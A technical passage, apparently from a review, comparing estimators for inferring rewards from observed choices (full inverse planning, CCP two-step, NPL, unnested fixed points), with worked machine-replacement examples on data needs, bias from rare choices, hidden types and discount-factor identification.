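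With a linear reward, full inverse planning needs only feature totals from the demonstrations, whereas the two-step estimator must estimate a whole policy. In a 16 × 16 grid with four moves, that policy has 768 free probabilities, compared with three totals for a reward with three features. A few demonstrations can give good estimates of the three totals even if they leave most of the grid unvisited.

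Sanghvi and colleagues tested this in Obstacleworld, a grid whose cells are marked as path, obstacle or goal. An expert who avoids some obstacles provides evidence about all of them. With few demonstrations, full inverse planning did well on every measure, while the two-step estimator and NPL predicted the expert's behaviour badly and had high EPIC distances. The methods became equally good as the number of demonstrations rose towards 50.

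The advantage disappears if every state has its own feature, as in the Mountain Car experiment. Estimating 10,000 feature totals takes about as much data as estimating the policy. All three methods did badly with few demonstrations and equally well with around 400. The fastest method is therefore the natural choice in this case, however much data there is.

The evidence is mixed for rewards represented by a neural network. The network learns its own features, so it is hard to predict how many demonstrations full inverse planning will need. In Objectworld, Sharma and colleagues found that full inverse planning matched the expert after about 20 demonstrations, while the CCP method needed about 40. Sanghvi and colleagues found no difference between the methods in a larger Objectworld with more colours, so saving computing time does not always require twice as much data. Even within the 2017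 paper, the methods needed similar amounts of data to reach a fixed target. When rewards varied between blocks of cells, the CCP method did worse with moderate amounts of data and caught up only after more than 60 demonstrations.

The location of the missing data also matters. In a test in Obstacleworld, Sanghvi and colleagues withheld the policy estimates for part of the grid. NPL still recovered the reward when the gap was a diagonal corridor, because the estimates on either side were enough to lead the agent to the goal. When the gap covered everything below the corridor, NPL failed completely. Full inverse planning did well in both cases.

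### How good was the competition?

A slow baseline inflates the speed-up of any method compared with it. In Mountain Car, each search step of full inverse planning took 115 seconds, of which value iteration took 106. Solving one linear system of the same size took 9 seconds. If policy iteration replaced value iteration and needed four such solves, as it did in Iskhakov and colleagues' tests on the bus-engine model, a search step would take about 45 seconds. The two-step estimator's advantage would then fall from 22-fold to about 9-fold, and NPL's from 7-fold to about 3-fold.

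The same change would not help in the 64 × 64 Objectworld. Value iteration took 2.9 seconds there and a single linear solve took 2.1, so four solves would have been slower. The hundredfold speed-up comes from faster search steps and fewer of them. Each step took 5.1 seconds in full inverse planning and 0.14 seconds in the two-step estimator, a ratio of about 37. Dividing the total times by these figures implies roughly 2,100 steps for full inverse planning and 700 for the two-step estimator, which accounts for the remaining factor of three. A better search might reduce both step counts.

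Economists had already argued about baselines. In 2012, Su and Judd reported that their constrained-optimisation method was up to a thousand times faster than the nested fixed point algorithm on the bus-engine problem, but they had tested the slow version of that algorithm, which uses only value iteration. In a comment published in 2016, Iskhakov and colleagues repeated the test with the faster version that Rust had used in 1987, which adds policy iteration.

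With 6,000 observations, both methods now took less than a tenth of a second at every discount factor. The nested algorithm converged in all 7,500 runs, while constrained optimisation failed in 84. With larger samples, the nested algorithm was faster, reversing the original ranking. At a million observations, the trend lines that Iskhakov and colleagues fitted give about 1.2 seconds for the nested algorithm and 16 seconds for constrained optimisation. The nested algorithm solves the planning problem without using the data, then uses the solution to compute the likelihood. Constrained optimisation does both at once, so it must process the whole data set repeatedly to find derivatives with respect to every state's value as well as every reward parameter.

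The speed of constrained optimisation also depended on how it was programmed. A version without exact second derivatives took about a hundred times as long as the version in the comparison. Iskhakov and colleagues still recommend constrained optimisation to people who don't want to write a specialised solver, provided the data set is not too big.

None of these tests included a CCP method, but they give a faster baseline to compare one against. If full inverse planning takes 0.07 seconds, there is little reason to accept noisier estimates to save time. Finite dependence, which economists developed to avoid planning, may also make full inverse planning faster. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how Aguirregabiria and Magesan used it to build a version of the value-iteration update whose error shrinks by more than the discount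 factor in each sweep. For example, if each sweep multiplied the error by 0.9 instead of 0.99, a millionfold reduction would take about 131 sweeps instead of 1,375.

### Unnested fixed points

When the reward is linear, the two-step estimator solves its linear systems once, before the search. With a neural-network reward, each trial reward requires solving a new linear system to value the observed policy, unless the analyst has stored the inverse matrix. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) introduces the unnested fixed point estimator, which solves the linear systems before the search whatever form the reward takes.

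It starts from estimated CCPs, like the two-step estimator, but fits log-odds instead of choices. With $a_0$ as a reference action, the correct reward should satisfy

$$\log\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi(a_0|s)} = r_\theta(s,a) - r_\theta(s,a_0) + \beta\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a_0)\big]V_\theta(s')$$

where $V_\theta$ is the value of the observed policy under the trial reward. For a wrong reward, the two sides differ. The analyst multiplies these differences by random weights and adds them up, repeats this with other random weights, and looks for the reward that makes the sum of the squared totals as small as possible. The number of totals must exceed the number of reward parameters.

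Each total involves the values only through one weighted sum, $\sum_s w(s)V_\theta(s)$. Since $V_\theta = (I-\beta F)^{-1}(\bar r_\theta+\bar\varepsilon)$, we can apply the inverse matrix to the weights instead of the rewards:

$$\sum_s w(s)V_\theta(s) = \sum_s \lambda(s)\big[\bar r_\theta(s)+\bar\varepsilon(s)\big], \qquad \lambda = w + \beta F^\top\lambda$$

Because the equation for $\lambda$ does not contain the reward, the analyst solves it only once for each set of weights and can then test any number of rewards by addition.

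In the machine example, suppose we want the value of a worn machine minus that of a good one. The weights are −1 for good and 1 for worn, and solving for $\lambda$ gives −1.156 and 1.156. The difference in value is therefore 1.156 times the difference in average payoff between the two states, whatever form the reward takes. At the true costs, the average payoff, including shocks, is 0.043 for a good machine and −1.156 for a worn one, so the difference in value is again −1.386.

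This technique does not carry over directly to the two-step estimator's logit regression. Because the softmax is nonlinear, the regression needs the future value of each action in each state, rather than a few weighted sums of those values. With 5,400 states and four actions, that would mean solving for 16,200 sets of weights.

Random weights waste some information. Oğuz and Bray therefore add a second stage, which uses the first estimate to calculate the best weights. They prove that the resulting estimate is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples, treating the transition probabilities as known. If the reward is linear, the second stage has a closed-form solution, so it needs no search.

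### Six estimators on one problem

Oğuz and Bray compared their two estimators with four others on a simulated grocery store that decides each day how much of a product to order. The unknown quantity is the cost of holding stock, which depends irregularly on demand, the stock of other products and the number of units held. They represented this cost with neural networks of 85 to 93 parameters and simulated about 1.07 million observations, with a daily discount factor of 0.9997. The state space had either 540 or 5,400 states, and they limited each run to seven days.

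The table shows results for the larger version. Times are averages for a single starting point with one of the two search algorithms, and the other columns cover both algorithms. The last column gives the share of variation in the true holding cost that each method's best estimate explained.

| Estimator | Runs unfinished after seven days | Average seconds | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
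| Full inverse planning | 62% | 433,586 | 95.4% |
| Two-step estimator | 60% | 443,627 | 97.4% |
| Two-step estimator, relative values | 13% | 273,470 | 98.6% |
| Unnested fixed point | 0% | 892 | 97.7% |

The version with relative values solves only for differences in value between states, which converge faster than the values themselves. It has the same likelihood as the ordinary two-step estimator.

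On the smaller problem, constrained optimisation explained at most 58 per cent of the variation, while every other method explained at least 97 per cent. Across the single-start comparisons, the unnested estimator was 435 to 7,575 times faster than full inverse planning.

Neural-network rewards can lead the search to poor local solutions, and the advantage grows when this makes several starting points necessary. Oğuz and Bray found that 80 to 86 per cent of runs, excluding those with constrained optimisation, ended with an error at least 50 per cent above the best result for the same set-up. They calculate that a 99 per cent chance of avoiding such a result requires at least 21 starting points. In the larger problem, the unnested estimator took 872 seconds to prepare and 20 seconds per start, or about 22 minutes for all 21. The other methods had to repeat all their work at every start.

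Surprisingly, the ordinary two-step estimator took slightly longer than full inverse planning. A likely reason is that solving a linear system by repeated sweeps converges no faster than value iteration, and it takes very many sweeps when the store discounts the future so little. The seven-day limit also shrinks the measured difference, since most runs of both methods hit it.

The two-step estimator in this comparison might well be as fast as the unnested one if it inverted its matrix once and reused the inverse. Oğuz and Bray mention this option but reject it as impractical in general, because the work grows with the cube of the number of states. With 5,400 states, however, the inversion takes about 160 billion operations, or 16 seconds at the ten billion a second assumed earlier. Valuing the policy for each trial reward would then take about 29 million multiplications, or three milliseconds.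 The five-day running times therefore do not show that CCP methods are slow with neural-network rewards.

Inverting the matrix becomes less practical as the number of states grows. With 100,000 states, it would take more than a day, and the result would fill 80 gigabytes. Sparse transitions further favor the unnested estimator, because they speed up each sweep while the inverse matrix usually remains dense.

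### The advantage that remains

The unnested estimator is a CCP method, so it avoids planning by using observed choice frequencies and needs enough data to estimate them. Econirl's developers advise against it when most states have few observations, and they recommend full inverse planning over the two-step estimator for the same reason.

With a linear reward, the unnested method is not much faster than the two-step estimator, because both solve a similar number of linear systems before the search. The unnested method is most useful for complicated rewards and state spaces that are small enough to list but too large for matrix inversion. For a small problem with a few reward parameters, well-programmed full inverse planning is already fast and makes better use of scarce data.

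When a CCP method saves time, the saving has to be weighed against the effort of collecting more data. In the 16 × 16 Objectworld with two colours, Sharma and colleagues' method saved 22 minutes of computing but needed about 20 more demonstrations. That is a good trade if the demonstrations are already in a database, but a poor one if an expert has to perform each one.

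## What happens when the choice probabilities are estimated badly?

CCP methods take logarithms of observed frequencies, and the logarithm of a small probability is very sensitive to error. A slight mistake about how often people make a rare choice can therefore become a large mistake about what they want. Solving the equations of the machine example for the two costs shows this directly. With $p_g$ and $p_w$ for the replacement rates of good and worn machines,

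$$R = \log(1-p_g) - 1.45\log p_g + 0.45\log p_w$$

$$c = \log(1-p_g) - 0.55\log p_g + 0.55\log p_w - \log(1-p_w)$$

| Estimated replacement rates (good; worn) | Replacement cost $R$ | Running cost $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10; 0.40 (correct) | 2.821 | 1.168 |
| 0.10; 0.50 | 2.921 | 1.473 |
| 0.05; 0.40 | 3.880 | 1.603 |

In the second row, the owner seems more eager to replace worn machines, so $c$ rises by about a quarter. $R$ also rises a little, because when wear is estimated to be worse than it really is, keeping a good machine looks riskier, and only a higher replacement cost can explain why the owner still keeps it 90 per cent of the time.

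The error in the third row is half as large in percentage points, but it raises $R$ by 38 per cent. The effect on $R$ depends on the proportional error, and 0.05 is half the true rate. With 100 visits to a good machine, about 6 per cent of samples would contain five replacements or fewer.

### Rare choices and zero counts

If an action's true rate is $p$ and the state is visited $n$ times, the logarithm of the action's observed frequency has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, which is 0.3 for a rate of 0.1 and 100 visits. The logarithm is also too low on average, by about $(1-p)/(2np)$, or 0.045 in this example, because underestimating the rate changes the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount. An observed rate of 0.07 lowers the logarithm by 0.357, while a rate of 0.13 raises it by only 0.262.

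With 100 visits to each state, the standard error is about 0.47 for $R$ and 0.25 for $c$, and the estimate of $R$ is about 0.06 too high on average. Four times as many visits would halve the standard errors and cut the bias to a quarter. In a model with hundreds of rarely visited states, random errors partly cancel across states, but the biases don't because they all have the same sign. Chou, Ridder and Shi (2024), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, credit Aguirregabiria and Mira with finding that this kind of bias can be serious in Hotz and colleagues' simulation estimator.

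If a choice is never observed in a state, its estimated frequency is zero, which has no logarithm. When the probability of replacement is $p$ per visit, the chance of seeing no replacements in $n$ visits is $(1-p)^n$, which is 12 per cent for a rate of 0.1 and 20 visits. At the 0.03 per cent monthly rate in Hotz and colleagues' simulations, the chance of seeing no replacements in 1,000 visits to a state would be 74 per cent.

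### What the zero Jacobian property protects

These errors are consistent with the zero Jacobian property, by which small errors in the CCPs have no first-order effect on the computed values. The replacement rates are used to compute the value of the future, but they are also the behaviour that the reward is fitted to, and the property covers only the first use. In the machine example, the error comes from the sample rather than from skipping the planning. Two costs can fit any two rates exactly, so full inverse planning would also infer a replacement cost of 3.880 from rates of 0.05 and 0.40.

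To isolate the error that the shortcut adds, suppose the analyst knows today's log-odds exactly but uses the wrong rate for good machines when valuing the future. The table compares the two-step estimator, which values the whole policy, with direct inversion through the renewal action.

| Good-machine rate used for the future | $R$ from the two-step estimator | $R$ from direct inversion |
|---|---|---|
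| 0.10 (correct) | 2.821 | 2.821 |
| 0.05 | 2.814 | 3.133 |
| 0.01 | 2.789 | 3.857 |
| 0 | 2.774 | undefined |
| 0.50 | 2.591 | 2.097 |

The two-step estimator can handle an estimated choice probability of zero because its shock term contains $p\log p$, which tends to zero with $p$. Direct inversion uses $\log p$ alone, which diverges. But the two-step estimator is robust only to small errors. An error of 40 percentage points shifts its estimate by 0.23, about thirty times as much as an error of five points.

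The property becomes more useful when the reward has fewer parameters than there are rates to fit. Suppose the analyst already knows $c$ and sees 5 replacements in 100 visits to a good machine and 40 in 100 visits to a worn one. Full inverse planning then gives $R = 3.065$, and the two-step estimator gives 3.068. Both are much closer than 3.880 to the true value of 2.821, because the worn machines now also provide information about $R$.

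### Smoothing, trimming and repeating

The crudest fix for zero counts is to replace them with a small positive number. Suppose the owner never replaced a good machine in 20 visits, and the analyst knows that the replacement rate for worn machines is 0.4.

| Treatment of the zero | Rate used | Estimate of $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add one observation of each action | 0.045 | 4.02 |
| Add half an observation of each action | 0.024 | 4.98 |
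| Raise the rate to a floor of 0.01 | 0.010 | 6.26 |
| Raise the rate to a floor of 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.60 |

The data are compatible with any rate up to about 14 per cent, so the answer depends almost entirely on the analyst's arbitrary choice. Dropping states where an action was never observed avoids that choice, but it makes rare actions look too common in the remaining sample, as happened in Hotz and colleagues' bus simulations.

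Smoothing and classifiers instead use data from other states to estimate the probabilities in each state. In tests on a version of the bus-engine problem, Arcidiacono and Miller predicted replacement with a logit model whose regressors were products and squares of mileage, route, time and a two-valued bus characteristic. The logit had 36 coefficients, while the bus-engine model distinguished 101 kinds of route and measured mileage in steps of 0.125. But a poorly chosen set of regressors gives wrong probabilities no matter how much data the analyst collects.

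Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, can also mislead. A classifier that gives good machines a replacement probability of 0.05 has the same accuracy as the correct model, because both predict "keep" every time. Its average log-loss is only slightly worse, at 0.346 instead of 0.325, but using it raises the inferred replacement cost from 2.821 to 3.880. For reward inference, the analyst should check whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, especially for rare actions.

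Further rounds of NPL also reduce the effect of a noisy first stage. But Kasahara and Shimotsu point out that NPL can fail to converge in games, and an analyst who then uses a two-step estimator instead may face a large bias again.

Estimating the transition probabilities is another source of first-stage error. In problems with two actions, Chou and colleagues avoid this step by using regressions to predict functions of later CCPs from the current state and action. Their method still needs good CCP estimates, but in their simulations it was about a thousand times faster than a CCP estimator with a flexible transition model, and its estimates were comparable or better.

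### Orthogonal scores

Another approach keeps the imperfect first stage and corrects for its effect. Suppose an estimating equation involves the average of some function $m(g(s))$, where $g(s)$ is the probability of an action in state $s$, and the analyst has only an estimate $\hat g$. To first order, using $\hat g$ shifts the average by

$$E\big[m'(g(s))\,(\hat g(s)-g(s))\big]$$

The analyst doesn't know $g$, but the observed choices average to it, so they can reveal the size of this shift. The corrected term for each observation is

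$$m(\hat g(s_t)) + m'(\hat g(s_t))\,\big[1\{a_t=a\}-\hat g(s_t)\big]$$

The second part averages to zero if $\hat g$ is right and cancels the first-order error if $\hat g$ is slightly wrong. This cancellation makes the estimating equation an orthogonal score.

For example, direct inversion uses $m(g)=\log g$. If smoothing raises the estimated rate for good machines from 0.10 to 0.13, the logarithm is −2.040 instead of −2.303, an error of 0.262. In a large sample the correction averages $(0.10-0.13)/0.13 = -0.231$, which brings the result to −2.271 and reduces the error to 0.032. Halving the first-stage error, so that the smoothed rate is 0.115, reduces the remaining error to 0.009, less than a third of 0.032.

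With only two states, the analyst could use the observed frequencies. The correction is useful when there are too many states for that, because it uses the prediction errors only as an average over all states. When an action is rare, a few observations can dominate that average, because the factor $1/\hat g$ is 100 when the estimated probability is 0.01.

Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed this construction for a wide range of first-stage estimates, including averages and regression functions. In general, the analyst must also estimate the weight that multiplies the prediction error. The remaining bias then involves products of two first-stage errors, or squares of one. First-stage errors therefore usually have to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the same condition as in the two-step estimator. With 10,000 observations and constants of about one, they must be well below 0.1, rather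 than below 0.01.

Even this condition can be hard to meet. For a twice-differentiable function of $d$ continuous state variables, the best rate a general smoother can guarantee is $n^{-2/(4+d)}$, which is fast enough only when there are three or fewer variables. With four or more, the first stage must exploit additional smoothness or some simpler structure in the data.

The first stage and the correction should use different data. A very flexible classifier can memorise the observed choices, which makes its prediction errors on those data, and therefore the correction, close to zero. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the data into parts and computing the correction for each part with a model trained on the others.

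Adusumilli and Eckardt add both devices to temporal-difference estimation. When states are continuous, their regressions estimate the transitions implicitly, and errors in this step do have a first-order effect on the reward. The general construction suggests what a correction must contain. For a discounted feature, the prediction error is the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$, and the correction is $\lambda(s_t,a_t)\,\delta_t$ with

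$$\lambda(s,a) = \psi(s,a) + \beta\,E\big[\lambda(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,|\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\big]$$

Here $\psi$ measures how strongly the estimating equation depends on the feature's value at $(s,a)$. The weight accumulates from the past because a mistake about one situation also distorts the value of every situation that leads to it. The correction therefore requires estimating one more recursive function.

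### Confidence intervals without a reward formula

These corrections assume that the reward has a few unknown parameters. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026), a later paper by the GenPQR researchers, removes that restriction. It starts from the reward $\log\pi(a|s)$, which differs from the true one only by potential shaping, $h(s)-\beta E[h(s')|s,a]$. Over a whole path, these differences add up to $h(s_0)$ on average, whatever policy produced the path, so they cancel when the analyst compares two policies from the same starting state.

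We can illustrate this with a machine that starts in good condition by comparing a policy of replacing it whenever it is worn with a policy of never replacing it, leaving out the shocks.

| Reward used | Value of replacing when worn | Value of never replacing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.755 | −9.556 | 0.801 |
| $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ | −3.570 | −4.371 | 0.801 |

The analyst can learn which policy the owner would prefer, and by how much, without an anchor action or a list of features. To answer questions about the reward itself, van der Laan and colleagues fix its average in each state, as in GenPQR.

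In both cases the answer is a smooth function of the observed policy and the transitions. With an orthogonal correction, researchers can therefore fit flexible models of the policy and the transitions and still get confidence intervals that are valid in large samples. The resulting estimator has the smallest variance attainable without a parametric reward model. The method can also estimate the value of behaving optimally after some actions become unavailable.

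The theory still requires first-stage errors to shrink fast enough. It also assumes that the discount factor is known, that everyone in the data follows the same policy, and that every choice probability has a positive lower bound, so it does not apply when people never take some action.

### When the frequencies describe nobody

Precise estimates of the choice probabilities can still be wrong for everyone. Suppose half of the machine owners replace 10 per cent of good machines and 40 per cent of worn ones, as before, while the other half replace only 2 per cent of good machines and 10 per cent of worn ones. An analyst who can't tell the two groups apart and pools their long-run records gets the results in the last row of the table.

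| Owners | Replacement rates (good; worn) | $R$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.100; 0.400 | 2.821 | 1.168 |
| Second type | 0.020; 0.100 | 4.616 | 0.970 |
| Pooled | 0.079; 0.217 | 2.914 | 0.719 |

The pooled estimate of running cost is lower than either type's true cost, so it is not even a rough average of the two. Owners who rarely replace machines spend more time with worn ones, so they account for 61 per cent of the worn-machine observations but 26 per cent of the good-machine ones. The pooled data therefore make owners look more tolerant of worn machines than either type is. More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. An orthogonal score would not help either, because the pooled frequencies are already correct averages for the population.

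Adding types to the model breaks the separation between the two steps. If $\rho_k$ is the share of type $k$, the log-likelihood of one person's record is

$$\log\sum_k \rho_k \prod_t \pi_k(a_t|s_t)$$

Without types, taking the logarithm turns the likelihood from a product into a sum, so the analyst can estimate parts of the model one after another. Adding types puts a sum inside the logarithm, which prevents this. Arcidiacono and Jones (2003), in *Finite mixture distributions, sequential likelihood and the EM algorithm*, showed how to make sequential estimation possible again with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between calculating the probability of each type and re-estimating the model with those probabilities as weights.

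### Estimating types and choice probabilities together

In 2011, Arcidiacono and Miller combined the EM algorithm with CCP estimation. Miller (2023), in *Relaxing Conditional Independence*, sets out the steps for Rust's buses when the analyst doesn't know each bus's make. After choosing initial type shares, CCPs and reward parameters, the analyst repeats four steps:

1. For each person $i$, calculate the probability of each type from the person's whole record:

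$$q_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k\prod_t \pi_k(a_{it}|s_{it})}{\sum_j \rho_j\prod_t \pi_j(a_{it}|s_{it})}$$

2. Set each type's share $\rho_k$ to the average of $q_{ik}$ over people.
3. Update each type's CCPs by counting choices, with each person's choices weighted by $q_{ik}$:

$$\hat\pi_k(a|s) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_t q_{ik}\,1\{s_{it}=s,\,a_{it}=a\}}{\sum_i\sum_t q_{ik}\,1\{s_{it}=s\}}$$

4. Re-estimate the reward by a logit regression with the same weights and the new CCPs.

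Suppose the two types of owner start with equal shares, and one owner keeps a worn machine in all five recorded periods. The probability of this is $0.6^5=0.078$ for the first type and $0.9^5=0.590$ for the second, so the owner belongs to the second type with probability 0.88. In step 3, each of this owner's choices counts as 0.88 of an observation for the second type and 0.12 for the first.

This calculation still ignores some evidence, because an owner whose record begins with a worn machine is already more likely to be the second type. Arcidiacono and Miller allow for this in their bus simulations by letting the initial type probabilities depend on the mileage and route at the start of the record.

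In step 3, if the problem is stationary, the analyst can instead set the new CCPs to the choice probabilities that the model predicts for each type, much as NPL does. This reduces noise by relying more on the model's assumptions than the weighted counts do. Neither version requires solving the planning problem.

The hidden trait can also change over time. The analyst then estimates the probability of moving from one type to another and calculates a separate type probability for each period, using choices from before and after that period. Full inverse planning can handle this too, but the analyst must solve the planning problem with the trait as an extra state variable for every trial reward.

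### How well the algorithm recovers hidden types

*CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2007), an early draft, contains two simulation tests. In the first, teenagers decide each period whether to leave school, stay and use drugs, or stay without using them. They learn how much they enjoy drugs only by trying them, and the analyst never observes their enjoyment. Each of the 500 simulations followed 5,000 teenagers for up to five periods.

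| Quantity | True value | Full inverse planning | CCPs from the model | CCPs from weighted counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of school without drugs | 0.2 | 0.069 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| Benefit of avoiding withdrawal | 0.4 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.105 |
| Payoff of drugs, low type | −15 | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.817 |
| Payoff of drugs, high type | 2 | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.099 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
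| Share of the high type | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The average estimates were close to the true values for all three methods, although the CCP versions slightly underestimated the discount factor, at 0.891 and 0.884. Arcidiacono and Miller describe the loss of precision as small. For the first payoff, however, the standard error with weighted counts is 41 per cent higher than with full inverse planning, and matching full inverse planning's precision would take about twice as much data.

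The second test simulated 3,000 markets for five periods each. Firms decided whether to enter or leave, and each market's demand switched between a high and a low level that the analyst couldn't see. Every competitor lowers the price, but firms also tend to enter when demand is high, which hides part of this effect. The true effects were −0.30 for one firm and −0.70 for two. A regression that ignored hidden demand gave −0.18 and −0.41, while the algorithm gave averages of −0.299 and −0.702 over 100 simulations. The algorithm's estimate of the chance that low demand would continue averaged 0.799, against a true value of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.028.

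Prices helped in this test because they gave the analyst a signal of demand besides the firms' choices. With such a signal, the analyst can first estimate the types and their CCPs without a model of the reward, and then apply an ordinary CCP estimator. This two-stage version gave similar results. It also extends the approach to problems without finite dependence, where the values do not cancel after a few periods.

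The published algorithm can settle on more than one solution, and Arcidiacono and Miller prove that the estimate converges to the truth only if the analyst picks the one with the highest likelihood. The analyst therefore has to try several starting points, and each run may take many iterations. In their simulations, Arcidiacono and Miller compared likelihoods 25 iterations apart to decide when to stop. The estimate also doesn't generally have the smallest possible variance, even in large samples.

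The analyst must also decide how many types to assume. Two types may be a poor approximation if people's tastes vary continuously, but each added type leaves fewer effective observations for estimating each type's CCPs. Rare choices then become a problem again, because an action that is uncommon overall may be almost absent for one type.

The algorithm estimates how common each set of preferences is in the population. Even with the right number of types, a person with a short record may still be hard to classify. Moshe Buchinsky, Jinyong Hahn and Joseph Hotz instead used cluster analysis to assign each person to a type. In the 2007 draft, Arcidiacono and Miller suggest that this works best for a small number of people with long records, while their own method suits large populations.

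## What if people do not plan as the model assumes?

Replacement rates of 10 and 40 per cent imply costs of $R = 2.821$ and $c = 1.168$ only if the machine's owner plans as the model assumes. The owner must choose by the softmax rule given the values of the actions, hold correct beliefs about wear, and discount the future by a factor of 0.9 each period. Choice data alone can't confirm any of these assumptions.

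### Five owners with the same behaviour

Repeating the earlier calculation with an unspecified discount factor $\beta$ gives

$$R = 2.197 + 0.693\,\beta, \qquad c = 1.792 - 0.693\,\beta$$

Every discount factor therefore fits both replacement rates exactly, and so does every belief about how likely a good machine is to wear out. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the owner thinks this probability is $q$ when it is actually 0.5, the costs that fit are $R = 2.197 + 1.248\,q$ and $c = 0.544 + 1.248\,q$.

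All the owners in the table replace 10 per cent of good machines and 40 per cent of worn ones.

| How the owner decides | $R$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 2.821 | 1.168 |
| Ignores the future | 2.197 | 1.792 |
| Thinks the probability of wear is 0.2 | 2.447 | 0.794 |
| Gives everything after today an extra discount of 0.7, and expects to keep doing so | 2.652 | 1.337 |
| Tosses a coin in a tenth of periods, without expecting to | 3.709 | 1.506 |

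An analyst who uses the standard model infers the values in the first row for all five owners. This overstates the running cost by 47 per cent for the owner who underestimates wear, and understates the replacement cost by 24 per cent for the owner who sometimes tosses a coin.

The same thing happens in larger problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is softmax-optimal for some reward. Such a reward exists at any discount factor below one, according to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018). So when the reward is flexible, a perfect fit is not evidence that people plan as the model assumes.

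Restricting the reward makes the model testable. Suppose the owner ignores the future and the analyst knows from maintenance bills that $c = 1.792$. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9, no value of $R$ fits both replacement rates. The best fit predicts that the owner replaces about 5 per cent of good machines and 46 per cent of worn ones, and an analyst with 1,700 periods of data would easily detect the mismatch. However, a false restriction can happen to fit the data, which then would not show that it is false.

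### Can choices reveal the discount factor?

To learn how much someone cares about the future, the analyst needs a change that affects future payoffs but not today's. Suppose the owner hears that, for the coming period only, a good machine that is kept will wear out with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. An owner who ignores the future will still replace 10 per cent of good machines. For an owner with a discount factor of $\beta$, the log-odds of keeping a good machine fall by $0.3 \times 1.386\,\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.9$ the replacement rate rises to 13.9 per cent. The analyst can therefore infer $\beta$ from how much the replacement rate changes.

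Abbring and Daljord turn this idea into a general condition. Suppose some action $a$ has the same immediate reward in two known states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a reference action $a^*$ always has a reward of zero. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s_1)}{\pi(a^*|s_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(a|s_2)}{\pi(a^*|s_2)} = \beta\, d^{\top}(I-\beta P^*)^{-1} m$$

where $P^*$ contains the transition probabilities under $a^*$, and $m(s) = -\log\pi(a^*|s)$. The vector $d$ measures how differently the choice between $a$ and $a^*$ affects the next state in $s_1$ and $s_2$. The analyst can estimate everything in this equation except $\beta$.

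More than one discount factor can satisfy such a restriction, because the right-hand side is generally a curve and can cross the observed value more than once. Economists had often assumed that the restriction determines a single discount factor. In one three-state example, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices. A person may respond weakly because they care little about a large difference in the future, or because they care a lot about a small one. If $a^*$ is a renewal or terminal action, the right-hand side is a straight line and at most one discount factor fits. If it takes $\rho$ periods of repeating $a^*$ to cancel the effect of today's choice, at most $\rho$ discount factors fit.

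The condition is more plausible in some settings than others. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues studied American drug insurance in which patients paid 25 per cent of costs while their yearly spending was between \$275 and \$2,510, then the full cost until it reached \$5,726. A prescription is presumably worth the same to a patient just below \$2,510 as to one far below it, but only a patient who thinks ahead will cut back before reaching that threshold. For Rust's buses, the analyst would need two mileages with equal operating costs, which Abbring and Daljord admit is questionable.

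### Present bias

Many people would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but would also rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. No constant discount factor explains both preferences if an apple is always worth the same. A common model adds a present-bias factor $b$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies everything after today:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + b\,\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

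$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

The person discounts by $b\beta$ between today and tomorrow, but only by $\beta$ between later periods. When tomorrow comes, they will again put extra weight on the present. People are called sophisticated if they foresee this and naive if they expect their future selves to be unbiased.

CCP methods still work for sophisticated people. The observed policy is the one the person expects to follow, so the equation for $v$ is the same linear system that the two-step estimator already solves. The analyst only has to multiply future value by $b$ when predicting today's choice. But the zero Jacobian property no longer holds, because the person's later choices don't maximise $v$ from today's point of view, so errors in the CCPs have a first-order effect on the estimated reward.

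*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies whether choices can reveal $b$ and $\beta$ separately. Two restrictions of the kind described above usually narrow $(b, \beta)$ to a finite number of pairs. With an infinite horizon and $J$ states, there are at most $J^2$ pairs. With a finite horizon, the analyst needs data on at least three periods, because two periods reveal only the product $b\beta$.

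In practice, the product $b\beta$ is much easier to estimate than either factor, because different pairs of values can fit the same behavior with nearly the same costs. In the machine example, the observed replacement rates imply costs of 2.652 and 1.337 if $b = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.9$. Swapping the two values changes these only to 2.639 and 1.350. An unbiased owner with a discount factor of 0.657 would have exactly the same costs as the owner with $b = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and would react the same way to the news about faster wear.

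Abbring and colleagues found the same imprecision in simulations and in data on margarine purchases. The price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a household enjoys its own brand today, but it helps predict future prices. This gave them 3,400 usable pairs of states. An earlier study of the same data, which assumed no present bias, had estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for more direct evidence, such as people choosing to restrict their own future options. Someone who locks up their savings without any immediate benefit probably expects to be tempted later.

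### Mistaken beliefs

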